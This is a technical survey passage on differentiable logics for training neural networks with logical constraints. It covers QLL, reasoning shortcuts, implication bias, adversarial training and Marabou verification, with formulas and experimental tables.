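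Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. When all the requirements hold, their "and" is a weighted average in which the lowest value has the largest weight:

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i e^{-\nu \tilde a_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu \tilde a_i}}, \qquad \tilde a_i = \frac{a_i - a_{\min}}{a_{\min}}$$

Higher values are truer here, and ν is a positive constant that controls how strongly the lowest value dominates. The connective is idempotent because it is an average, and the average of equal numbers is that number. But the result depends on how the values are grouped. With ν = 1, combining 1 and 1 first and then the result with 3 gives 1.24, while combining 1 and 3 first and then the result with the other 1 gives 1.11. Adding or moving brackets in a specification can therefore change its score.

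The connective's result can also fall when one of its inputs rises. If one value is 1 and the other rises from 2 to 3, the result falls from 1.27 to 1.24, because the higher value's weight shrinks faster than the value grows. The gradient would then discourage an improvement. This does not happen when the values are close together.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow and colleagues instead give up exact idempotence in Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). Its values run from −∞ for completely true to +∞ for completely false, with 0 as the boundary, and "not x" is −x. A network's score with its sign reversed is already a value of this kind. For "and" and "or", QLL uses smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, built from the log-sum-exp function:

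$$x \wedge_h y = \frac1h \log\left(e^{hx} + e^{hy}\right) \qquad x \vee_h y = -\frac1h \log\left(e^{-hx} + e^{-hy}\right)$$

As the positive hardness h increases, the two operations approach the ordinary maximum and minimum. Higher values are more false, so the maximum represents "and".

Both operations are associative, because nesting them only adds more exponentials inside the same logarithm. They are not idempotent, since "x and x" equals x + (log 2)/h. At h = 5, which Flinkow and colleagues used in their main experiments, repeating a statement raises its value by 0.14, whereas in DL2 it doubles the loss.

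The derivative of "x and y" with respect to x is

$$\frac{e^{hx}}{e^{hx} + e^{hy}}$$

This is a softmax, so the two derivatives are positive and sum to 1, and the more violated statement gets the larger share. For values of 1 and 0.5 with h = 5, the shares are 0.92 and 0.08, whereas the ordinary maximum gives 1 and 0. In the running example, with a known to be true and h = 1, the derivatives with respect to the scores are −0.99 for b and −0.003 for c. The derivative for b is about as large in magnitude as with semantic loss, and Gödel logic gives c a derivative of zero.

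QLL's loss also keeps a gradient after a statement becomes true. In DL2, the comparison "x is at most y" has a loss of max(x − y, 0), which is flat once the comparison holds. QLL uses x − y, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Flinkow and colleagues need this because they train on the worst input they can find near each example, and they search for that input by following the loss's gradient. If the loss is flat around an example that satisfies the constraint, the gradient can't guide the search towards a nearby violation.

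The smooth operations make the loss match the logic less closely. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true exactly when its value is at most 0, but only for infinite hardness. At h = 5, if x and y are both slightly false, with values of 0.1, then "x or y" has a value of −0.04 and wrongly appears to hold. QLL also still depends on how a formula is written. For "(p or q) and (p or r)" with every score at 0, its gradient for p is twice its gradient for q. The soft count gives the same ratio, while semantic loss gives 3 to 1.

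Flinkow and colleagues found that networks trained with QLL passed formal verification more often than networks trained with the other differentiable logics they tested. They have no proof that a low QLL loss implies that the constraint is satisfied, and their experiments do not separate the effect of QLL's smooth connectives from the effect of its unbounded range of values.

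## Satisfying the constraint for the wrong reason

A constraint loss can reach zero without the network learning what the rule was meant to teach. One way is vacuous satisfaction, in which the network satisfies "if P then Q" by predicting that P is false. Another is a reasoning shortcut, in which the outputs satisfy the constraint and match the labels, but the atoms have the wrong meanings.

### Lowering the premise

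In the running example, the soft violation count pushes a down more than three times as hard as it pushes b up, mainly because of the clause (not a, or b). Let p be the output for a rule's premise and q the output for its conclusion. The clause's value is p(1 − q), so its derivative is 1 − q with respect to p and −p with respect to q. The premise gets the stronger push whenever

$$p + q < 1$$

Descent then continues in the same direction. If it updates the outputs directly in very small steps, p² − (1 − q)² stays constant, so p goes to 0 if p + q starts below 1, and q goes to 1 if p + q starts above 1. From p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the premise p falls to 0 while the conclusion q rises only to about 0.15.

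Other losses have the same dividing line, p + q = 1. The masked gradient pushes p and q equally when P is true and Q is false, so the premise p crosses 0.5 first if it starts closer to 0.5 than q does, which again means p + q < 1. Gödel logic pushes only the literal closer to true, which is "not P" under the same condition. The dividing line is the same because "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", and these losses treat the two forms identically.

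Lowering the premise P is the right correction when P is false. For example, if a driving model labels a parked car as crossing, the penalty for violating the rule that anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist should lower the score for "crossing", not raise the score for "cyclist". Lowering P is an error when P is true, and the clause alone does not distinguish the two cases.

### Examples that have nothing to do with the rule

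*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and shows that irrelevant examples strengthen it. Most examples in a dataset do not meet a given rule's premise, so they already satisfy the rule. Their loss is small, but its derivative with respect to p is still 1 − q, which is close to 1 when the conclusion is also false.

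The sigmoid weakens this push but doesn't remove it. For an irrelevant example with p and q both at 0.05, the derivative with respect to the premise's score is about 0.045. For a relevant example with both at 0.5, the derivative with respect to the conclusion's score is −0.125. Nine such irrelevant examples therefore push the premise down with a total strength of about 0.41, over three times as strongly as the relevant example pushes the conclusion up.

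He and colleagues demonstrated the effect on points with a colour and a shape, where every blue point was a circle and every circle was blue. The network had labels for shape only, plus one rule linking blue to circles. With the rule "if blue, then circle", the network initially predicted the colours correctly but stopped predicting blue as training continued. With the rule "if circle, then blue", it even got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

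The remedy from He and colleagues gives less weight to examples with a small loss and needs no extra labels. One version ignores losses below a cutoff, and another squares each loss, which multiplies its gradient by twice the loss. They report that this works better than the unmodified losses, especially when rules are missing or labels are scarce. However, it changes only the balance between examples. Squaring p(1 − q) doesn't change the ratio between the downward push on p and the upward push on q within an example, so training still makes the premise of a relevant example false when p + q < 1. The masked gradient has a similar effect to the cutoff, since it ignores every example whose thresholded premise is false.

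### Fixing the premise and weighting the literals

The most direct remedy is to make the premise a known fact, like *a* in the running example, so that only the conclusion receives a gradient. CL-STE does this in digit addition, where the label supplies the sum. It reaches 97.5% digit accuracy, but this figure does not show how much fixing the premise contributed. The remedy requires an input or label that establishes the premise, so it cannot help when the premise is itself a prediction.

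Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, address that case with dual variables, which are adjustable weights on the literals. If the costs of "not P" and "Q" are p and 1 − q, the loss for the clause is

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \; \tau\,p + (1-\tau)(1-q)$$

Training adjusts τ gradually along with the network, so both literals receive gradient until τ settles at 0 or 1. The method, which needs no extra labels, also sets the constraint's weight from an estimate of the typical violation size, raising the weight as violations shrink.

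However, the minimum gives all the weight to the literal with the lower loss, which is "not P" exactly when p + q < 1. Once τ has settled, the method therefore has the same dividing line as the other losses, p + q = 1. Any advantage must come from what the network learns while τ is still changing.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with handwritten digits, removing the labels of all 6s and adding the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6". They report 98.8% accuracy, about the same as with full labels. A network that never recognises a 6 could not exceed about 90%, so their network must have learned to recognise 6s.

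Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, got a very different result when they tested the method on a version of this task. Their comparison also includes Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars, and their own method, which evaluates rules as matrix operations. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

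| Method | Digits correct | Upside-down 6s not classified as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Dual variables | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Without the constraint, the network classified two-thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s, so the premise was usually true. After training with semantic loss, it no longer classified any of them as 9s, and it had not learned to recognise any 6s. Irrelevant examples cannot explain this, because every unlabelled image in the experiment was a 6.

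The dividing line may help explain why the two tests of dual variables disagree. The output for 9 on an upside-down 6 can be high once the network has learned the 9s, while the output for 6 starts near 0 because the network has no labels for it. The two outputs then add up to about 1, and small differences in training could determine which literal ends up satisfying the clause.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to an encoding that requires nearly binary outputs, but their formula doesn't require this. For this rule it gives a violation of max(0, p − q), which is zero when both outputs are 0.2. The formula does push p down and q up equally hard, stopping once q reaches p. The method was less reliable in other tests. It recognised 65.6% of 9s when 9 was the unlabelled digit, and 42.4% of 6s in a different collection of handwriting.

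### Swapped digits with correct sums

Reasoning shortcuts can occur even when every premise is a known fact. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with images of the digits 0 to 3. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, and each pair is labelled with its sum, 3. If the network classifies every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, the second pair still sums to 3, so every predicted sum matches its label and the constraint loss is zero.

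The network could also swap 0 and 3, or exchange the two pairs by classifying 0 and 3 as 1 and 2 and vice versa. These three choices can be combined freely, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one mappings from true digits to predicted digits, only one of which is correct.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define such shortcuts formally. Let g be the true values of the atoms, let β be the function that gives the label the rules assign to those values, and let α map the true values to the network's values. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

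$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct map. This counts only maps that give each g a single value, though a network can also mix several such maps. If the data contain every combination of values and the network can represent any map, a label produced by M combinations multiplies the number of valid maps by M^M. For example, suppose the label indicates whether two bits differ. Each of the two labels has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 valid maps and 15 shortcuts. If the same network processes each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to flip both bits.

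### Symmetries in the rules

Shortcuts come from symmetries, which are changes to the atoms that leave every label the same. In the driving rule Marconato and colleagues use, "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", swapping the two atoms never changes the decision. In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, renaming the digits keeps a valid board valid, so labels for validity alone allow 24 ways of naming the digits.

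Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for swaps of two values is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each digit after the first to exceed the previous digit by 1, modulo 3. No swap of two values preserves these rules, but adding 1 to every digit modulo 3 does.

Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. For smaller problems, Takemura and colleagues use a logic-program solver to search for a second valid mapping before training.

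Ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts if the same network classifies each image separately and all pairs occur. Adding a digit to itself gives a sum that identifies the digit, since 0 + 0 has the label 0, 1 + 1 has the label 2, and so on. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem for this setting that, as the error rate on sums approaches zero, the error rate on digits is at most of the order of the square root of the error rate on sums. This is why the systems compared earlier could learn digits from sums alone.

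### Why more data and better gradients do not help

The number of shortcuts depends on which combinations of digits occur in the data, so more examples of the same combinations do not change it. Marconato and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, a shortcut fits the labels as well as the correct mapping does. New combinations can rule out shortcuts because they add equations that α must satisfy.

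A better gradient does not help either, because a shortcut is a global minimum of the loss, so the exact gradient is zero there, just as at the correct mapping. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes shortcuts as optima of the training objective, which better training alone cannot remove. Independent outputs add to the problem because, as van Krieken and colleagues showed, they bias the network towards certainty even when several answers fit.

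A shortcut does no harm if only the labels matter and new data resemble the training data. It becomes dangerous when the atoms are used under other rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. If its network has confused pedestrians with red lights, the ambulance would drive on when people are in the road.

### Adding tasks, rules and combinations

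Extra information removes shortcuts by breaking symmetries. The table shows how many one-to-one mappings remain in the example with the digits 0 to 3:

| Information added to the two sums | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 2 |
| Labels for the 1s | 2 |
| The new sum 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| The product and the larger digit | 1 |
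| Labels for the 0s and the 1s | 1 |

Takemura and colleagues say that labelling the 1s leaves four mappings, but that is the number when different digits may share a value.

The product and the comparison are extra tasks that need new labels for each pair but none for the digits. Training on both sums and products still leaves shortcuts in an example with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), although Marconato and colleagues state that it leaves only the correct mapping. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, so a task that depends on the order of the digits is also necessary.

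Adding a rule can sometimes remove the need for more labels. If the added rule is that red and green lights cannot be on together, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights violates it whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. The addition task has no comparable rule.

Takemura and Inoue tested new combinations on a task with the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sums fix 0 and 1 but allow three mappings for the other digits, including one that maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3. Their matrix method and NeurASP both classified 41.1% of digits correctly. About 41% of the digits from 0 to 4 in the standard test set are 0s and 1s, so the networks probably learned those two and got the rest wrong. The matrix method therefore did not remove the shortcut by itself, even though the label fixed the premise of every rule.

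Adding the sum 0 + 2 leaves only the correct mapping. Accuracy rose to 97.4% for NeurASP and 68.3% for the matrix method, and both exceeded 99% when 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 were also added. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, and semantic loss never exceeded 27.1%. Since only the correct mapping fits, these two methods failed to minimise the loss rather than finding a reasoning shortcut. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, far below chance, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

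### Labels and prototypes

Labels for the atoms themselves are the most direct remedy, but labelling only some of them may not be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several remedies on an addition task that includes only some pairs of digits. They measured how well the networks recognised individual digits by the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

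| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The same labels, reconstruction and entropy | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one image per digit | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes, one image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The reconstruction term requires the network to redraw the image from its outputs, and the entropy term rewards it for using all the digits. Both discourage the network from merging different digits, but neither penalizes a network that consistently swaps two digits. They need no labels, and on their own they improved DeepProbLog and semantic loss only slightly.

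A prototype is a reference point for an atom. The network turns each image x into a vector f(x), and the prototype μ for a digit is the average vector of its labelled images. The probability of digit c depends on the distance to each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mu_{k}\rVert^2}}$$

The constraint loss still trains the network on unlabelled images, but now it has to move each image's vector relative to the labelled ones. Pretraining on the same labelled images, with over 150 altered copies, did much worse. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per atom can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, provided that each atom's images form a separate cluster.

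That condition is harder to meet outside simple images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 atoms in each of 126 images of real driving scenes. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score only from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

Prototypes were also less stable in a later test on the addition task. Galván-López and colleagues reran semantic loss with prototypes and got a digit accuracy of 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points over ten runs, compared with 98% in the original. They attribute the spread to some runs still learning shortcuts. Their method lists the digit combinations that fit each label, weights them by closeness to the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. It reached 96.4% with one labelled image per digit, while a similar search without prototypes reached 27.3%.

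If labeling every atom is too expensive, an ensemble can help people choose which atoms to label first. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks to fit the same labels while encouraging them to give the atoms different meanings. In the driving example, the networks would agree on green lights but disagree on pedestrians and red lights. People should therefore label pedestrians and red lights first, although the disagreement does not remove the shortcut.

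## Whether a trained network meets the specification

Even if the atoms have their intended meanings and the constraint loss is low at the end of training, the network may often break the rule. Four different claims can lie behind a report that a network "satisfies" its constraint:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss is low | An average over the training data | How many examples still break the rule |
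| The network obeys the rule on test points | Its outputs for each test input | Inputs slightly different from the test points |
| The network survives an attack | A search for violations near each test point | Violations that the search missed |
| The network obeys the rule throughout a region | A proof that covers every input in the region | Inputs outside the region |

For instance, an average loss of 0.01 over 10,000 examples could come from a network that has a loss of 1 on 100 examples and obeys the rule on the other 9,900, or from a network that has a loss of 0.01 on every example and never obeys the rule.

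### Training on the worst input found

A rule about a region has the form "for every input x that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q". In image classification, P usually means that no pixel of x differs from a given image by more than a small amount ε. *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) lets P set any lower and upper bounds on the inputs. One of its examples is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. If another aircraft is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", but it may choose any of four turns. Training cannot satisfy this rule by making P false, because P concerns sensor readings, which the network does not control.

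A region contains far too many inputs to train on, so training looks for a bad one near each example x̂. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{average over } \hat x \text{ of } \Big[ L_{\text{data}}(\hat x) + \lambda \max_{x \in B(\hat x)} L_{\text{constraint}}(x) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and B(x̂) is the region around x̂. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the input to raise the constraint loss:

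$$x \leftarrow \Pi_B\big(x + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{constraint}}(x))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the region back to the region's edge. An ordinary training step then changes the weights to lower the loss at the input the search found.

The same search can be used to attack the finished network, much more effectively than sampling inputs at random. Suppose the gap between the true class's score and a rival's score depends linearly on 784 pixels, with the same sensitivity s to each. Changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction shrinks the gap by 784sε. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total effect has a standard deviation of only about 16sε. The worst input is therefore about 48 standard deviations from a typical random one.

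PGD can still miss violations, because it follows a local gradient and stops making progress where the loss is flat.

### What Marabou establishes

Marabou is a verifier, a program that checks whether any input in a region makes a trained network break the rule. It works on networks built from linear layers and simple units such as the ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and outputs 0 for negative ones. Each ReLU is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign, so Marabou combines linear programming with a logical search over the possible signs. It finds an input that breaks the rule, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer.

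The number of sign combinations can double with each extra ReLU, which is why verification is practical only for small networks or small regions. A proof also covers only the network, rule and region that Marabou checked, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

### The 2026 verification experiments

In their 2026 paper on Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues compared adversarial attacks with formal proofs on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 340 photographs of dice, 68 of them for testing. They trained networks with QLL, DL2, the STL logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas and, in some experiments, four fuzzy logics. The baseline was a network trained on labels alone. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, attacked the test images, and gave the verifier Marabou 30 seconds per image on a random sample of the test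 set.

They used these constraints:

- Classification robustness requires the true class to keep the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness requires the true class's score to stay above a fixed threshold.
- The clothing/footwear rule requires a garment's true class to outscore every kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The network may mistake a shirt for a coat, but not for a boot.
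- The dice rule requires exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces, since a photograph can't show both. A weaker version only forbids predicting both.

The next table gives the results for classification robustness on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The "own loss" attack follows the gradient of the loss used in training, and the "QLL loss" attack uses QLL for every network. All figures are average percentages.

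| Training | Accuracy | Survived, own loss | Survived, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

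The network trained with Gödel logic survived its own attack on 94.7% of images, but only because the attack searched poorly. Marabou verified none of the images it checked and left only 0.4% undecided, so it found a real violation near almost all of them. Random sampling would have been just as misleading. For the network trained on labels alone, 94.0% of random inputs near the test images obeyed the rule, yet the QLL attack found a violation near every test image.

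The search was weak because the fuzzy-logic losses are flat once the true class has the higher score. Training used the same search, which found few violations, so the resulting network was about as fragile as one trained on labels alone. On the weaker dice rule, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks had the same average accuracy (83.8%) and verified satisfaction (12.4%) as the labels-only networks, so the constraint loss probably had no effect on them.

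QLL's average verified share of 46.0% was far higher than the others, but its standard deviation across seeds was 23.2 points. DL2 averaged 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which would fit one run near 49% and four near 1%. When Marabou checked regions of half the radius, the verified share rose to 88.2% for QLL and 38.6% for DL2, but stayed at zero for the fuzzy logics.

There is also a simpler explanation for QLL's success on this constraint. The QLL formula compares the true class c with every class, including itself, so with scores z and hardness h its loss is

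$$\frac1h \log \sum_i e^{h(z_i - z_c)}$$

At h = 1, this loss equals the cross-entropy. Training on it at the worst input found is ordinary adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers robust. At h = 5, the setting in the table, the loss is the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by five, with the result divided by five. Flinkow and colleagues did not include ordinary adversarial training as a baseline, so their results do not show whether QLL improves on it.

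### Clothing, footwear and dice

The clothing/footwear rule gives a better test of QLL as a logic, because it is not a standard classification loss. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1:

| Training | Accuracy | Survived, own loss | Survived, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
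| QLL, h = 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| QLL, h = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |

All these constraint-trained networks look almost perfect when tested with their own attacks, but their verified shares range from 25.8% to 97.4%. The paper's introduction gives the 97.4% figure, obtained at hardness h = 1, while its main table uses h = 5 and gives 87.2%. Greater hardness brings QLL closer to ordinary logic, so the better result at h = 1 counts against the idea that this closeness is what helps, though the gap is small compared with the variation between seeds.

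On the dice rule, networks trained with DL2 and the fuzzy logics survived their own attacks on 86% to 92% of images, but Marabou verified only 3% to 6%, no better than the 6.2% for training on labels alone. It verified 14.7% for QLL, or about ten of the 68 test images, and 10.6% for STL. On the weaker rule, which forbids predicting two opposite faces, STL did slightly better than QLL when both used a setting of 5 (73.5% against 69.7%). At their best settings they were nearly level, at 82.4% and 82.9%. QLL was not the best in every comparison, although the paper describes it as consistently better than any other logic.

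Flinkow and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences. The clearest evidence comes from strong classification robustness, a single comparison with no "and" or "or". DL2 and QLL differ here only in that DL2's loss stops at zero once the comparison holds. On MNIST, Marabou verified 24.2% of images for networks trained with DL2 and 93.4% for those trained with either QLL or STL. But a network can satisfy this constraint by giving every class a high score, so the proof does not guarantee that the predicted label stays the same.

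The role of the connectives is less clear. STL has the same unbounded range as QLL, but training with it produced no verified results for ordinary classification robustness. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to STL's gradients, which differ more than QLL's from those of the exact maximum. They also attribute QLL's better results to its responsive "and", but product logic has a responsive "and" too, and it performed as badly as Gödel logic.

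The paper describes its experiments as purely demonstrative. The networks had two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, followed by two fully connected layers. They were kept small so that Marabou could finish verifying them. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

### What a loss value implies

Verification takes so much computation that a guarantee based on the loss alone would be valuable. Many differentiable logics come with a theorem of this kind. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) states the conditions. In DL2, a constraint holds exactly when its loss is 0; in a fuzzy logic, when its truth value is 1; and in STL, when its value is above 0.

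*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) objects that the condition for DL2 is of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. A DL2 loss can reach 0 at a single input, but its average over a whole dataset rarely does. Under the theorem, any positive loss means only that the constraint is violated, whether the loss is 0.001 or 1,000. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that lowering the loss from 1,000 to 0.001 brings the network closer to satisfying the constraint.

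Their alternative is to let satisfaction come in degrees. If the QLL loss at an input is ℓ, the degree of satisfaction is

$$e^{-\ell}$$

A loss of 0 gives a degree of 1, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.90, and a loss of −1 gives 2.72. By the adequacy theorem, the degree equals the constraint's provability in a proof system where each proof has a numerical strength. The provability is the greatest strength that proofs can reach or approach. The system's axioms are the network's outputs and the labels at that input, and each inference rule combines strengths by a fixed arithmetic operation.

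Every loss value thus has a logical meaning, and lowering the loss always makes the constraint more provable. The loss is linked to the degree of satisfaction by definition, so the theorem's substantive claim is the link to proofs. The theorem holds at every hardness, but at finite hardness a degree above 1 does not guarantee ordinary truth. In the earlier example, "x or y" has a value of −0.04 and a degree of satisfaction of 1.04, although x and y are both false.

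For a constraint in CNF, a short calculation gives a safe margin. QLL's "and" is never below the true maximum, and its "or" over k literals is below the true minimum by at most (log k)/h. The constraint therefore holds at an input whenever

$$\ell \le -\frac{\log k}{h}$$

where k is the length of the longest clause. For two-literal clauses at h = 5, a loss of −0.14 or lower is enough. This resembles the bound of 1/2^k on the soft violation count, below which thresholding breaks no clause.

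Neither result covers a region of inputs. Capucci and colleagues' theorem applies to one input at a time, and their logic can't express "for every input in the region". The input has to be found with PGD, and if PGD misses the worst one, a low loss at other inputs doesn't prove that the constraint holds throughout the region. Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic with quantifiers that integrate over inputs. A proof over a region also needs a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. If a constraint holds at an image with margin m, and the margin shrinks by at most K per unit of change in the input, then there is no violation within a distance of m/K. m can't be determined from a DL2 loss, which is zero whenever the constraint holds, whatever the margin.

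Mistakes can also arise before training, when logical clauses are translated into a loss. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, formalised six logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found and corrected errors in the literature. Their proofs establish properties of the logics but do not establish properties of any trained network.

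### Choosing the constraint weight

Comparisons between logics also depend on the constraint weight λ. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) tried 15 weights from 0 to 10, training separately for each combination of weight, dataset, constraint and logic. They kept the weight that best combined accuracy and compliance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the chosen weights ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for one of the fuzzy logics.

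Flinkow and colleagues found no easy way to shorten the search for a good penalty weight, λ. Compliance did not rise steadily with λ, so results at a few weights did not predict the rest, and short training runs did not reliably predict longer ones. A poor choice of λ could reverse the ranking of the logics. One CIFAR-10 rule required, for example, that the network rate an image resembling a car as more likely to show a truck than a dog. Compliance was 48.7% with labels alone, 52.2% with DL2 and 90.7% with the best fuzzy logic. Flinkow and colleagues thought a poor λ was the most likely reason for DL2's weak result, so the comparison is weak evidence about which logic is better.

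Increasing the penalty's weight could also reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a Łukasiewicz logic penalty with a weight of 4 raised compliance from 84.3% to 97.3% but lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 64.6%.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, call the 2023 comparison unfair for this reason. They replaced the search with GradNorm, the method GradSAT uses to balance clauses. They also began using PGD to find violations, because the training images alone contained too few for the constraints to have much effect.

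The 2026 experiments used a simpler rule:

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{data}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{constraint}} \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The constraint's contribution to each step is then always half as large as the data's. This avoids a separate search for each logic, but α must still be chosen, and a single value may suit some logics better than others. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the data loss and raises the constraint loss. The setting therefore helps to protect accuracy, but it can't guarantee that the network satisfies the constraint.

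### Layers that guarantee the constraint

An output layer can enforce a constraint by making forbidden outputs impossible. Flinkow and colleagues name four designs: the semantic probabilistic layer (2022), CCN+ (2024), the disjunctive refinement layer (2024) and the probabilistic algebraic layer (2025).

The semantic probabilistic layer removes every forbidden assignment and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If q(v) is the probability of assignment v before the correction, the layer's output is

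$$P(v) = \frac{q(v)}{Z} \;\text{ if } v \text{ satisfies the constraint, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where Z is the total probability of the satisfying assignments. In the running example, with outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) treated as independent, Z is 0.727. If a is known to be true, the only allowed assignment is (1, 1, 1), so the layer gives it a probability of 1 even though the network's output for b was 0.1.

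Semantic loss also computes Z, which generally requires a circuit compiled from the constraint. Semantic loss uses that circuit only in training, but the layer needs it for every prediction. The layer is therefore impractical for constraints without a compact circuit.

The layer also changes what the network learns. Training on a correct label y minimises

$$-\log P(y) = -\log q(y) + \log Z$$

which is the ordinary data loss minus the semantic loss. The network thus gains nothing by avoiding forbidden assignments, because the layer removes them anyway. Taking the layer away after training could leave a network that breaks the rule more often than one trained without it.

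Another kind of layer, such as the one in CCN+, needs less computation and corrects the outputs directly. For the rule "if a, then b", it can replace b with the larger of a and b, so that b is true after thresholding whenever a is. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, b rises to 0.7. This always satisfies the rule, but if the network was wrong about a and right about b, the layer makes b wrong too. A constraint loss could have lowered a instead.

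The disjunctive refinement and probabilistic algebraic layers extend the approach to constraints on real numbers that leave gaps between permitted values, such as "below 1 or above 2". Francobaldi argues in a doctoral thesis that methods for enforcing properties still work only for particular properties and architectures, and proposes a framework, SMiLE, for enforcing general properties in arbitrary networks.

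For the dice rule, a layer that chooses the higher-scoring face in each of the three opposite pairs satisfies "exactly one" for every possible image, without needing an attack, verifier or constraint loss. Training with QLL achieved verified satisfaction on only 14.7% of images. The layer guarantees that the predicted set of faces is physically possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction matches the photograph.

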